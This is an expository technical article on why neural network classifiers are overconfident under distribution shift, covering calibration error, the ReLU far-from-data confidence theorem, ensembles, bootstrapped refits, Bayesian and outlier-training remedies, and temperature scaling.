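# Overconfident neural networks under distribution shift, and how ensembles and bootstrapped refits reveal unstable fits

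## Confidence, distribution shift and retraining

A neural network classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its developers fit it to examples with known answers, and on new examples of the same kind, the class with the highest probability is usually correct. On other kinds of input, the network can give a high probability to a wrong class. For example, a network fitted to handwritten digits may classify a picture of a shoe as "2" with a probability of 99%. A second network, fitted to the same digits from a different random starting point, may classify the same picture as "7", also with a probability of 99%.

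Those figures are an illustration, but the pattern is familiar. Google PAIR's 2023 interactive explainer, *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, describes a digit classifier that labels a shoe "2" with 100% confidence. It also explains that separately trained networks give different answers on such pictures because training generally doesn't constrain a network's output away from the training data. Someone with only the first network would have no reason to doubt its 99% confidence. Training the second gives them a reason, because "2" and "7" cannot both be 99% likely. But if both networks had returned "2", their agreement would not have proved that the picture showed a 2.

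### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ is the logit of class k. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, the one for the predicted class. Suppose a three-class network assigns logits of 6, 1 and 0 to the shoe.

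| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Probability with all logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 6 | 403.4 | 99.1% | 88.3% |
| "7" | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| "8" | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% | 4.4% |

Halving the logits keeps the predicted class the same but lowers the confidence from 99% to 88%. Doubling them would raise it above 99.99%. Confidence therefore depends on how far apart the logits are, and the formula has no term for how close the input is to the training data. For ReLU networks, a very common family, there is a proof that confidence can approach 100% on sufficiently distant inputs. The formula also has no option for "none of these", because the three probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows.

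### Calibration

A confidence of 99% is too high if fewer than 99% of the predictions made at that confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the usual definition of calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is calibrated if, among its predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct. For example, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right.

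A finite test set rarely has many predictions with a confidence of exactly 0.8, so researchers group predictions into bins of similar confidence. They then average the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The result is the expected calibration error, ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accₘ − confₘ|, where bin m holds nₘ of the n predictions and has accuracy accₘ and average confidence confₘ.

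| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.115. Nearly all of it comes from the top bin, where confidence was 90% but 70 of 100 answers were correct.

This kind of overconfidence also occurs on ordinary inputs. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on standard test images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and found that its average confidence was well above its accuracy. For an older five-layer network, the two closely matched. They offer a plausible explanation, though they don't claim to have established the cause: once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising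 the probabilities on those examples further. These measurements describe networks from 2017, and later designs need to be measured separately.

A low ECE also means little without the model's accuracy. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated. If half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, a model that answers "cat, 50%" every time has an ECE of zero but can't tell cats from dogs.

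### Corrupted inputs and inputs of no known class

An ECE measures a model's calibration on one dataset. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, and Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two kinds.

A mild shift changes the input, but the correct label is still one of the classes the network can choose. For example, a photograph of a cat might be blurred, or taken years later with a different camera. Accuracy usually falls, which is tolerable if confidence falls with it. Researchers can check this with expected calibration error (ECE) because every picture still has a correct label.

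When an input belongs to none of the classes a network can choose from, every prediction is wrong, so researchers measure confidence instead of accuracy. Confidence should be low, but often it isn't. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on Not-MNIST, a dataset of letters. Most of the methods they compared still made high-confidence predictions.

A model can cope with corrupted inputs and still fail badly on unknown classes, so good behaviour on the former is poor evidence about the latter. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports results for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. Their confidence stayed at reasonable levels on two difficult variants, one with artificial corruptions (ImageNet-C) and one with hard natural photographs (ImageNet-A). On ImageNet-O, whose images belong to none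 of the training classes, all of them were extremely overconfident. The single networks and the ensembles were more confident on these unknown classes than on the known ones. Part of this overconfidence is by design, since the makers of ImageNet-O selected images on which an existing network was already confident.

### Two ways to refit a model

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat a trained network as a function of the data set and the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A refit repeats the training procedure with a new seed, resampled data, or both.

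Changing the random seed is mostly harmless on ordinary test data. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best seeds passed 95%. To check whether those seeds produced better networks, the researchers split the test data in half and trained 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths. After long training, a network's accuracy on one half hardly predicted its accuracy on the other, so the best seeds' extra half a percentage point was mostly due to the particular test images.

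*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trains networks to judge whether the objects in a picture are the same or different. Every run started from identical pretrained weights, and only the batching of the training examples varied. In the two configurations that generalized best, one or two seeds out of five still did substantially worse on all three test sets of unfamiliar pictures. Five seeds are few, but because the gap recurs on all three sets, it probably comes from differences between the trained networks rather than luck with the test images.

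Networks trained from different seeds can also have similar accuracy but differ widely in certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a verifier can prove that no small alteration changes the predicted class. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that, for networks that identify frost on Mars, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.198% in accuracy and 11.8% in certified robustness. Some of the variation in robustness is also noise. The correlation between robustness on two sets of test images fell as low as 31.1% for these networks, compared with at least 96.6% for networks trained on handwritten digits.

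The other way to refit is to resample the data. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the bootstrap as a way to estimate, from a single sample, how much a statistic would vary from one sample to another. A bootstrap sample has as many records as the original, drawn at random from it with replacement. With ten records, numbered 1 to 10, the draws might be 4, 9, 4, 1, 7, 10, 7, 2, 9, 4. Record 4 appears three times, records 7 and 9 appear twice, and records 3, 5, 6 and 8 do not appear. A network fitted to this sample trains on six of the ten records and gives extra weight to the three that repeat.

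Six is close to the expected number. A single draw misses a given record with probability 9/10, and ten independent draws all miss it with probability (9/10)¹⁰, or about 0.35, so on average about 65% of the records appear at least once. With n records, the chance of missing a given one in n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368 as n grows. A large bootstrap sample therefore contains about 63% of the original records.

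Refits can also be combined into a better predictor. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, trained one model on each of many bootstrap samples and combined them by averaging or by vote, a method he named bagging. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed building a deep ensemble by training several networks, five by default, on the full data set with different seeds and averaging their probabilities. They left out the resampling because it made their results worse. Random starting weights and random data order already gave them enough variety, and a bootstrap sample omits more than a third of the distinct examples. Jain and Bates avoid that loss by giving every record a random weight, so that none drops out.

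Averaging the two networks' predictions for the shoe lowers the confidence, as one would hope, because the networks disagree. One puts 99% on "2", the other puts 99% on "7", and the average puts about 50% on each.

### Wrong confidence, unstable predictions and stable errors

Three different things can go wrong here, and people need different data to detect each of them.

A network's confidence can be wrong, as when it is 90% confident in its predictions but only 70% of them are correct. Measuring this error requires only one network and a set of labelled examples.

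Fit instability is how much a prediction or a ranking changes from one refit to another. For class labels, the usual measure is churn, the share of predicted labels that differ between two refits. Measuring instability requires at least two refits but no ground-truth labels, so it is useful where correct answers are slow or expensive to get.

And predictions can be stable and wrong. Refits alone cannot reveal this, because all of them return the same answer.

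Breiman's experiments contain an old example of how far stability and correctness can separate. He classed nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example, as stable, and decision trees and neural networks as unstable. On a set of radar measurements of the ionosphere the nearest-neighbour classifier was wrong 36.5% of the time, and bagging left that figure exactly where it was. Single trees were wrong 11.2% of the time, and bagged trees 7.9%. (On three of the six data sets where he compared them, nearest neighbour beat the single trees, so instability is no mark of quality either.)

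Neural networks can also share errors. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave letters to an ensemble trained on digits, its members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) distinguishes wrong agreement, where two networks both label a picture of a dog "cat", from wrong disagreement, where one labels it "horse" and the other "cat". An ensemble can recover when some members err and most of the others are right, but if its members keep making the same mistake, so does the average. Hepburn and colleagues found wrong agreement more often among networks that training had brought to the same region of low loss than among networks from separate regions, so an ensemble drawn from one region offers less protection than its size suggests.

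*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that the level of agreement needed to trust an answer depends on how the errors are distributed. If the wrong answers split evenly between two alternatives, neither can receive more than half of all answers, so an answer with more than half must be correct. If all the errors fall on one alternative, no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is correct.

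In practice, models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Refits of a single model have, if anything, more in common than these different models, since they share an architecture and most or all of their training data.

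In theory, if an ensemble is calibrated for each class, the rate at which its members disagree equals their error rate, so accuracy could be estimated from agreement without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested that assumption on two shifted image collections, ImageNet-R and RxRx1, and found that calibration failed on both. Agreement still ranked models well by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. It could therefore help someone choose between two models under shift, but not estimate the chosen model's accuracy.

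## ReLU networks far from their training data

The hidden units of a ReLU network compute max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a weak condition, such a network's confidence tends to 100% along almost any straight line away from the origin. The proof also explains why some remedies fail.

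### Why confidence grows with distance

The ReLU function max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so inputs that switch on the same hidden units go through the same arithmetic. On the set of all inputs with the same on-off pattern, every logit is therefore an affine function (a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant). Each such set is a polytope, a convex region with flat sides, and a network has only finitely many of them. The same holds for networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

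Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx form a ray from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so at some distance the ray enters a region that it never leaves. There, class k has the logit α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the row of weights for class k in that region and aₖ is a constant. The gap between classes k and j is

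zₖ − zⱼ = α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ).

Only the first term changes with α, growing in proportion to it. If class k has the largest value of vₖ · x, its lead over every other class grows without limit, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in the region. If the two leading classes had identical rows, the gap between them would stay constant and neither could reach 100% confidence. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. But an example is easy to build by hand. A network with the single hidden unit max(0, x) gives the same output for every negative x, so its confidence is constant there. The theorem covers "almost any" direction because two classes with different rows can still tie exactly along a few directions.

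A one-dimensional example shows how quickly the effect appears. Suppose a network separates class A from class B using a single number x, its training data lie between −3 and 3, and the logit gap in favour of A is 0.5x. Two hidden ReLU units can produce this gap, since 0.5 × max(0, x) − 0.5 × max(0, −x) = 0.5x. The network's confidence in A is then 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5x)).

| x | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence with T = 2 |
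|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.924 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 40 | 20 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

The network is 73% confident at x = 2, which is surrounded by training examples, and 99.995% confident at x = 20, which has none nearby.

The last column divides the logits by a temperature T, a common way to calibrate a network on ordinary data. With T = 2 the gap is 0.25x, so the network reaches each confidence level at twice the distance. Its confidence is 0.73 at x = 4, 0.993 at x = 20 and 0.99995 at x = 40. Raising T increases these distances further, but confidence still approaches 1 as x grows for any finite T.

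A radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, becomes less confident far from its training data. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), one for each training example xᵢ, and every term shrinks towards zero as x moves away from xᵢ. Far from all the examples, the logits are all close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues also derive how far x must be from the training examples to keep the confidence below a given level. For example, with two classes, γ = 1, and absolute differences between the two classes' weights that sum to 10, a point at a distance of 2.5 from every training example gets a confidence of at most 51%. Both kinds of network use the same softmax function, so the ReLU network's overconfidence comes from its logits, which change linearly as x moves far from the data.

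### Which inputs and networks the theorem covers

Hein and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers. For each image of random noise, they searched for the smallest multiplier α that made a network 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers from street photographs).

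Most of the rescaled inputs are no longer valid images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 and scaling an input up far enough pushes some of them out of that range. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, and it can't by itself explain why a digit classifier labels a shoe a "2" with near certainty. When Hein and colleagues clipped the rescaled noise back to the permitted range, the standard networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. These images are saturated noise, though, so the unjustified confidence on them is poor evidence of how the networks behave on a blurred photograph or an unfamiliar animal.

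Some inputs, such as time, have no natural upper limit. A doctor forecasting the progression of Alzheimer's disease can ask about any future date. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports that, on synthetic and real data, predictions already reach their limiting distribution a few years beyond the observations, so the region far from the training data can begin within the period the forecast is meant to cover.

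The proof also depends on the straight pieces, but many newer networks use smooth functions such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other. This is probably because a layer contains units facing in both directions. The paper warns that the theorem does not automatically extend to smooth functions, and a single measurement does not prove that it does.

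The argument fails for networks with layer normalization, which rescales the hidden values separately for each input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalization doesn't guarantee this, because it keeps the logits bounded only on the training set. Even bounded logits can produce very high confidence, since with two classes a logit gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

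### What averaging several networks does

Suppose M ReLU networks, trained from different seeds, all receive the input αx. As α grows, each network's probability for one class tends to 1, though that class may differ between networks. The ensemble's average probability for class k therefore tends to the fraction of the M networks that predict k, and its confidence tends to the largest of these fractions.

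| How five networks split | Limit of the ensemble's confidence |
|---|---|
| All five choose one class | 100% |
| Four and one | 80% |
| Three and two | 60% |
| Five different classes | 20% |

The limit is therefore lower when the networks disagree, but it stays at 100% when they all agree. Even if each of five networks picks a different class, their average for the leading class is still at least 20%, whereas complete uncertainty among 100 classes would mean 1%.

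How often all the members agree depends on how tightly the training data constrain the networks in the direction of the new inputs. Five networks that chose between two classes by independent coin tosses would all agree in one case out of 16, but refits are not independent. In the one-dimensional example, every network that fits the data well has learned that A lies to the right, and unless its line bends beyond x = 3, it will still predict A at x = 1,000. An ensemble would then be just as certain as a single network. Ensembles are more useful in directions where the data barely constrain the networks, because the members can differ there.

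An ensemble has to average its networks' outputs after the softmax. An average of ReLU networks' logits is still made of finitely many straight pieces, so the theorem applies to it too. Suppose one network has a logit gap of 0.5x between classes A and B, and another has a gap of −0.3x. At x = 100, the first gives A a probability of almost 100% and the second gives B almost 100%, so the average probability of each class is 50%. Averaging the logit gaps instead gives 0.1x, which at x = 100 puts the probability of A at 99.995%.

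More elaborate measures of uncertainty also fail to show how far an input is from the training data. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several of them, computed from ensembles or from repeated runs with randomly disabled units, converge to fixed values far from the data. These values may be high where the predictions disagree, but they stop changing as the input moves further away.

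### Uncertainty about the weights

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over possible weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) analysed how this changes the limit that a two-class network's confidence approaches as inputs move far from the training data.

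In the example, the gap is a slope times x. If the slope is uncertain, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, then the gap at x has mean m = 0.5x and standard deviation s = 0.25x. The uncertainty grows with distance just as the gap does. A standard shortcut, the probit approximation, gives the averaged confidence as

σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For large x, the 1 under the root becomes negligible and x cancels, leaving σ(0.5 / (0.25 × √(π/8))) = σ(3.19), or about 0.96.

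| x | Fixed slope | Uncertain slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.936 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.954 |
| 100 | above 0.99999 | 0.960 |

The confidence now levels off at 96%, which is still very high for a region without data. This limit depends only on the ratio of the mean slope to its standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the limit would be about 83%.

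Counting votes gives a result close to the 96% from the approximation. About 97.7% of slopes drawn from this distribution would be positive, and every network with a positive slope would end up certain of A, so the confidence of an infinitely large ensemble would tend to 97.7%. In an ensemble of five, all the slopes would be positive about 89% of the time, and its confidence would then tend to 100%.

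Kristiadi and colleagues mostly used a Laplace approximation to get a distribution over the network's weights. It centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets the spread from the curvature of the loss. Where the loss rises steeply, the data constrain the weights tightly, and where it is flat, the weights could have been quite different. The method doesn't require retraining the network, and with two classes the predicted labels stay the same under the probit approximation. Kristiadi and colleagues also proved that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone is enough to bound the confidence, which reduces the computation needed.

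A test of the last-layer Laplace approximation used pairs of easily confused classes from four image collections, with noise images multiplied by 100. On the noise, standard networks had an average confidence between 98.8% and 100%, and temperature scaling left it between 95.9% and 100%. The Laplace approximation lowered it to between 50.6% and 67.5%, where 50% would be ideal. It also lowered confidence on ordinary images. For the pair of MNIST digits, average confidence on the test set fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, which is probably too low, since the predicted labels don't change and digit classifiers are rarely wrong.

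The theorem doesn't apply to networks with more than two classes, and the results for them vary more. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method cut the confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%. It barely lowered the confidence of the MNIST network, which was still 99.9%. An approximation that covered all the layers lowered it to 55.6%. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all the Bayesian methods perform well this far from the data, which is hard to reconcile with the last-layer method's 99.9% on MNIST.

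In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, the same researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), remove the overconfidence that remains in the limit. They trace it to the variance of the gap, which grows with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. They add a random function with mean zero whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The ratio inside σ then shrinks like 1/√x, and confidence approaches 1/K. Adding a variance of 0.01x³ to the example hardly changes the confidence at x = 2 but lowers it to 68% at x = 100 and 52% at x = 10,000.

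For real images, guarantees about the limit matter less than performance on other image collections. Kristiadi and colleagues measured this performance by setting a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images and counting how many images from five other collections also passed. The table gives the percentage of images from each of these collections that passed, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Single network | Deep ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | Laplace with cubic variance |
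|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 3.6 |
| SVHN | 17.8 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 63.0 |

The deep ensemble beat the single network on digits and house numbers but did worse on both sets of photographs. The cubic variance did best throughout, but Kristiadi and colleagues had tuned that version using artificial noise images. When they tuned it on ordinary images alone, the figure for CIFAR-10 was 29.6%, almost the same as without the extra variance.

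### Training on noise and other proxy outliers

Developers can train a network to give low confidence on inputs that don't belong to any class, instead of changing how it computes uncertainty. They need a supply of such inputs, and the results depend heavily on where those inputs come from.

Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise images in two training methods. In the simpler one, CEDA, these images make up half of every training batch, and the loss penalizes high confidence on them. The second, ACET, searches before each training step for a change to the noise image, of at most 0.3 per pixel, that raises the network's confidence as much as possible. It then penalizes the confidence on the changed image. The table shows average confidence, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

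| Input | Standard | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

CEDA lowers the network's confidence on noise similar to the noise used in training, but a deliberate search can still find nearby inputs that get high confidence. ACET fixes this problem. Both methods also made the network much less confident on images of house numbers, which neither had used in training, without reducing accuracy. They did not help on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10.

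The theorem still applies to networks trained with either method, because they are still ReLU networks. For CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. For MNIST, the median rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵, which is too large for any sensor to produce, while for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

If noise is too unlike real photographs, one can try to make outliers that resemble them more closely. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) compress each training image into a short vector. They then compute an optimal transport map, the most efficient way to move a continuous cloud of points onto these vectors, which divides the space into one cell for each vector. Where the vectors of neighbouring cells point in very different directions, they mix the two vectors and decode the mixture into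 an image that looks like a blend of classes. They train the classifier to give every class equal probability on these images.

On CIFAR-10 this reduced average confidence on house numbers from 84.2% to 13.2%, and on CIFAR-100 images from 86.0% to 64.8%. In the same comparison, average confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 80.2% with CEDA and 82.4% with ACET, so the blended images helped where noise had been weakest. Tang and colleagues state that their method doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but in their tables the error rate rises from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.9% to 26.4% on ImageNet.

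Their calibration results also need checking. For the network trained on CIFAR-100 with the blended images, they report an accuracy of 72.3% and an average confidence of 83.9% on ordinary test images. They also report an expected calibration error of 0.069, but it can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.116.

### Adding a class for everything else

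A more direct idea is to add a "none of these" class and train the network to assign outliers to it. In an ordinary ReLU network, this doesn't guarantee that the network will choose that class far from the training data. The extra logit there is another affine function, and any class's logit may have the steepest slope in a given direction.

Rashid and colleagues' method, PreLoad, ensures that the extra class has the largest logit far from the training data. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the network's features, while the extra logit is a weighted sum of the squared features with positive weights. Along a ray, the features grow in proportion to distance, so the extra logit grows with the square of distance and eventually exceeds all the others. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) gives a related guarantee for a classifier combined with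 a separate detector.

The extra class may overtake the others only very far from the training data. Suppose the one-dimensional example has logits of 0.5x for A, 0 for B and 0.01x² − 3 for the extra class. At x = 20, the network still assigns A a probability of 99.98%, and the extra class overtakes A only at about x = 55. The crossover point depends on the outliers used in training. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 miscellaneous images.

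A test on noise multiplied by 10,000 again used a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. PreLoad accepted none of the noise in any run on any of five data sets. A standard CIFAR-10 network accepted all of it, and so did a network trained with Outlier Exposure, which teaches uniform confidence on a collection of real outlier images. A network with an ordinary "none" class accepted an average of 20% over five runs, with an error of ±20 points. One run that accepted all the noise and four that accepted none would produce exactly these figures, and in that case the seed determined whether the safeguard worked.

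The ranking changes on realistic image collections. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, PreLoad accepted 6.0% of images from other datasets, a network with an ordinary "none" class 5.7%, Outlier Exposure 11.7% and the standard network 51.1%. PreLoad's extra guarantee made no measurable difference on these images. Most of the benefit came from training an extra class on real outliers.

### Feature collapse and distance-aware networks

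An RBF network becomes uncertain far from its training examples, but putting an RBF-like output on top of a deep network does not guarantee the same behavior. Such an output measures distance between features, the hidden values that the network computes from an input, and training can give very different inputs similar features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this as feature collapse, where the network maps an unfamiliar input to a region of feature space occupied by the training data.

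Adding a second input value to the earlier example is enough to produce feature collapse. Suppose each input is a pair (x, y), only x matters for telling A from B, and the training data have y close to 0. A network can classify the training data using x as its only feature. The inputs (2, 0) and (2, 1,000) then have identical features, so any output layer must treat them the same. Feature collapse can happen with bounded inputs, so unlike the theorem, it can account for confident errors on ordinary images. Retrained networks may also discard y if keeping it doesn't help them fit the training labels.

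Distance-aware networks try to prevent the collapse with a two-sided constraint on the features f:

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small input changes from causing huge feature changes. The network with the single feature x violates the lower bound because it gives two inputs that are 1,000 apart the same features.

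Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures how close an input's features are to those of each class, and during training it penalizes features that change too little or too much when the input changes. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which limits how much each layer can stretch distances and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose variance increases with distance from its training data. Both methods need one network and one pass per prediction, while an ensemble of five networks needs five of each.

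In networks with skip connections, a limit on stretching gives the lower bound on distances as well as the upper bound. A residual block computes x + g(x). If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor L below 1, the block preserves at least 1 − L of every distance. With L = 0.5, each block preserves at least half, but ten blocks in a row guarantee only 0.5¹⁰, about a thousandth. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly with depth, although real networks may shrink distances less than the worst case allows.

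*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects to the approach on similar grounds. A small upper bound makes the features of random inputs cluster more tightly around their mean, which encourages the collapse that the constraint is meant to prevent. The paper proposes a method that doesn't rely on the constraint. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead builds both bounds into the architecture. With this change, DUQ networks trained on pictures of clothing became better at recognizing that digits and letters differed from their training data.

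An uncertain output layer gives mixed results when the features are unconstrained. In their first paper, Kristiadi and colleagues also trained networks with a Gaussian process on top of ordinary features. When trained on CIFAR-10, these networks had an average confidence of 56.5% on the extreme noise, compared with 98.7% for the standard network, and 50.6% on house numbers, compared with 62.5%. On photographs of rooms, their confidence was slightly higher than the standard network's, at 77.9% compared with 74.5%. Feature collapse would produce this pattern if the networks gave rooms features similar to those of the training classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues didn't examine the features.

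Rashid and colleagues found an even sharper contrast with Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which estimates how densely the training data fill the space around an input's features. It rejected every far-away input but accepted 38.0% of realistic images for CIFAR-10, far more than PreLoad did, and 47.7% for MNIST, where a standard network's plain confidence let through only 10.9%. However, they appear to have fitted the density to a standard network's features, so the comparison may be a poor guide to how the method performs with the distance constraint.

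## Image classifiers on corrupted photographs

Classifiers are also too confident on blurred or noisy photographs, which are much closer to the training data than the inputs in the theorem. Corruption lowers their accuracy far more than their confidence. Much of this overconfidence comes from the training loss, which keeps falling as logits grow, even after the network picks the right class.

### Logit growth under cross-entropy

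Developers usually train a classifier by minimizing cross-entropy. For one example, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class and log is the natural logarithm. With two classes, if the logit of the correct class is higher than the other by g, the loss is log(1 + e^(−g)). If the logit of the wrong class is higher by g, the loss is log(1 + e^g).

| Logit gap | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss if 90% are right |
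|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 5.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 1.000 |

An example is classified correctly when its logit gap is above zero, but the loss on it keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero at any finite gap. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss on every example. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart, but ever more slowly, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This slope is −0.119 at a gap of 2 and −0.00005 at a gap of 10.

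The network gets some new images wrong. If it is right on 90% of them, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where confidence is also 90%, and rises at larger gaps. If the network makes no mistakes on the training images, the average loss on those images keeps falling as the gap grows, so this minimum does not appear during training.

Guo and colleagues observed the effect in 2017 while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the cross-entropy on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Increasing that penalty kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy, so tuning those networks for accuracy alone would tend to select an overconfident one.

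Label smoothing changes the loss so that it has a minimum at a finite gap. With two classes and 5% smoothing, the target for the labelled class is 97.5% instead of 100%, and the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.7. Entropy regularization penalizes very confident predictions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested both methods on eight image collections with real shifts, such as a different mammography scanner or wildlife photographs from new locations. Neither method was reliable alone. For networks trained from scratch, combining them gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight collections, before any later correction, and roughly halved it on two of them.

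### Temperature scaling

A developer can also correct the confidence after training by dividing every logit by a temperature T. This method, called temperature scaling, doesn't change the network's weights or predicted classes. The developer chooses the single T that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out labelled images. If a two-class network's logits differ by 5 on every held-out image and it classifies 90% of them correctly, the best T is 5/2.2, or about 2.3, which lowers its confidence from 99.3% to 90%.

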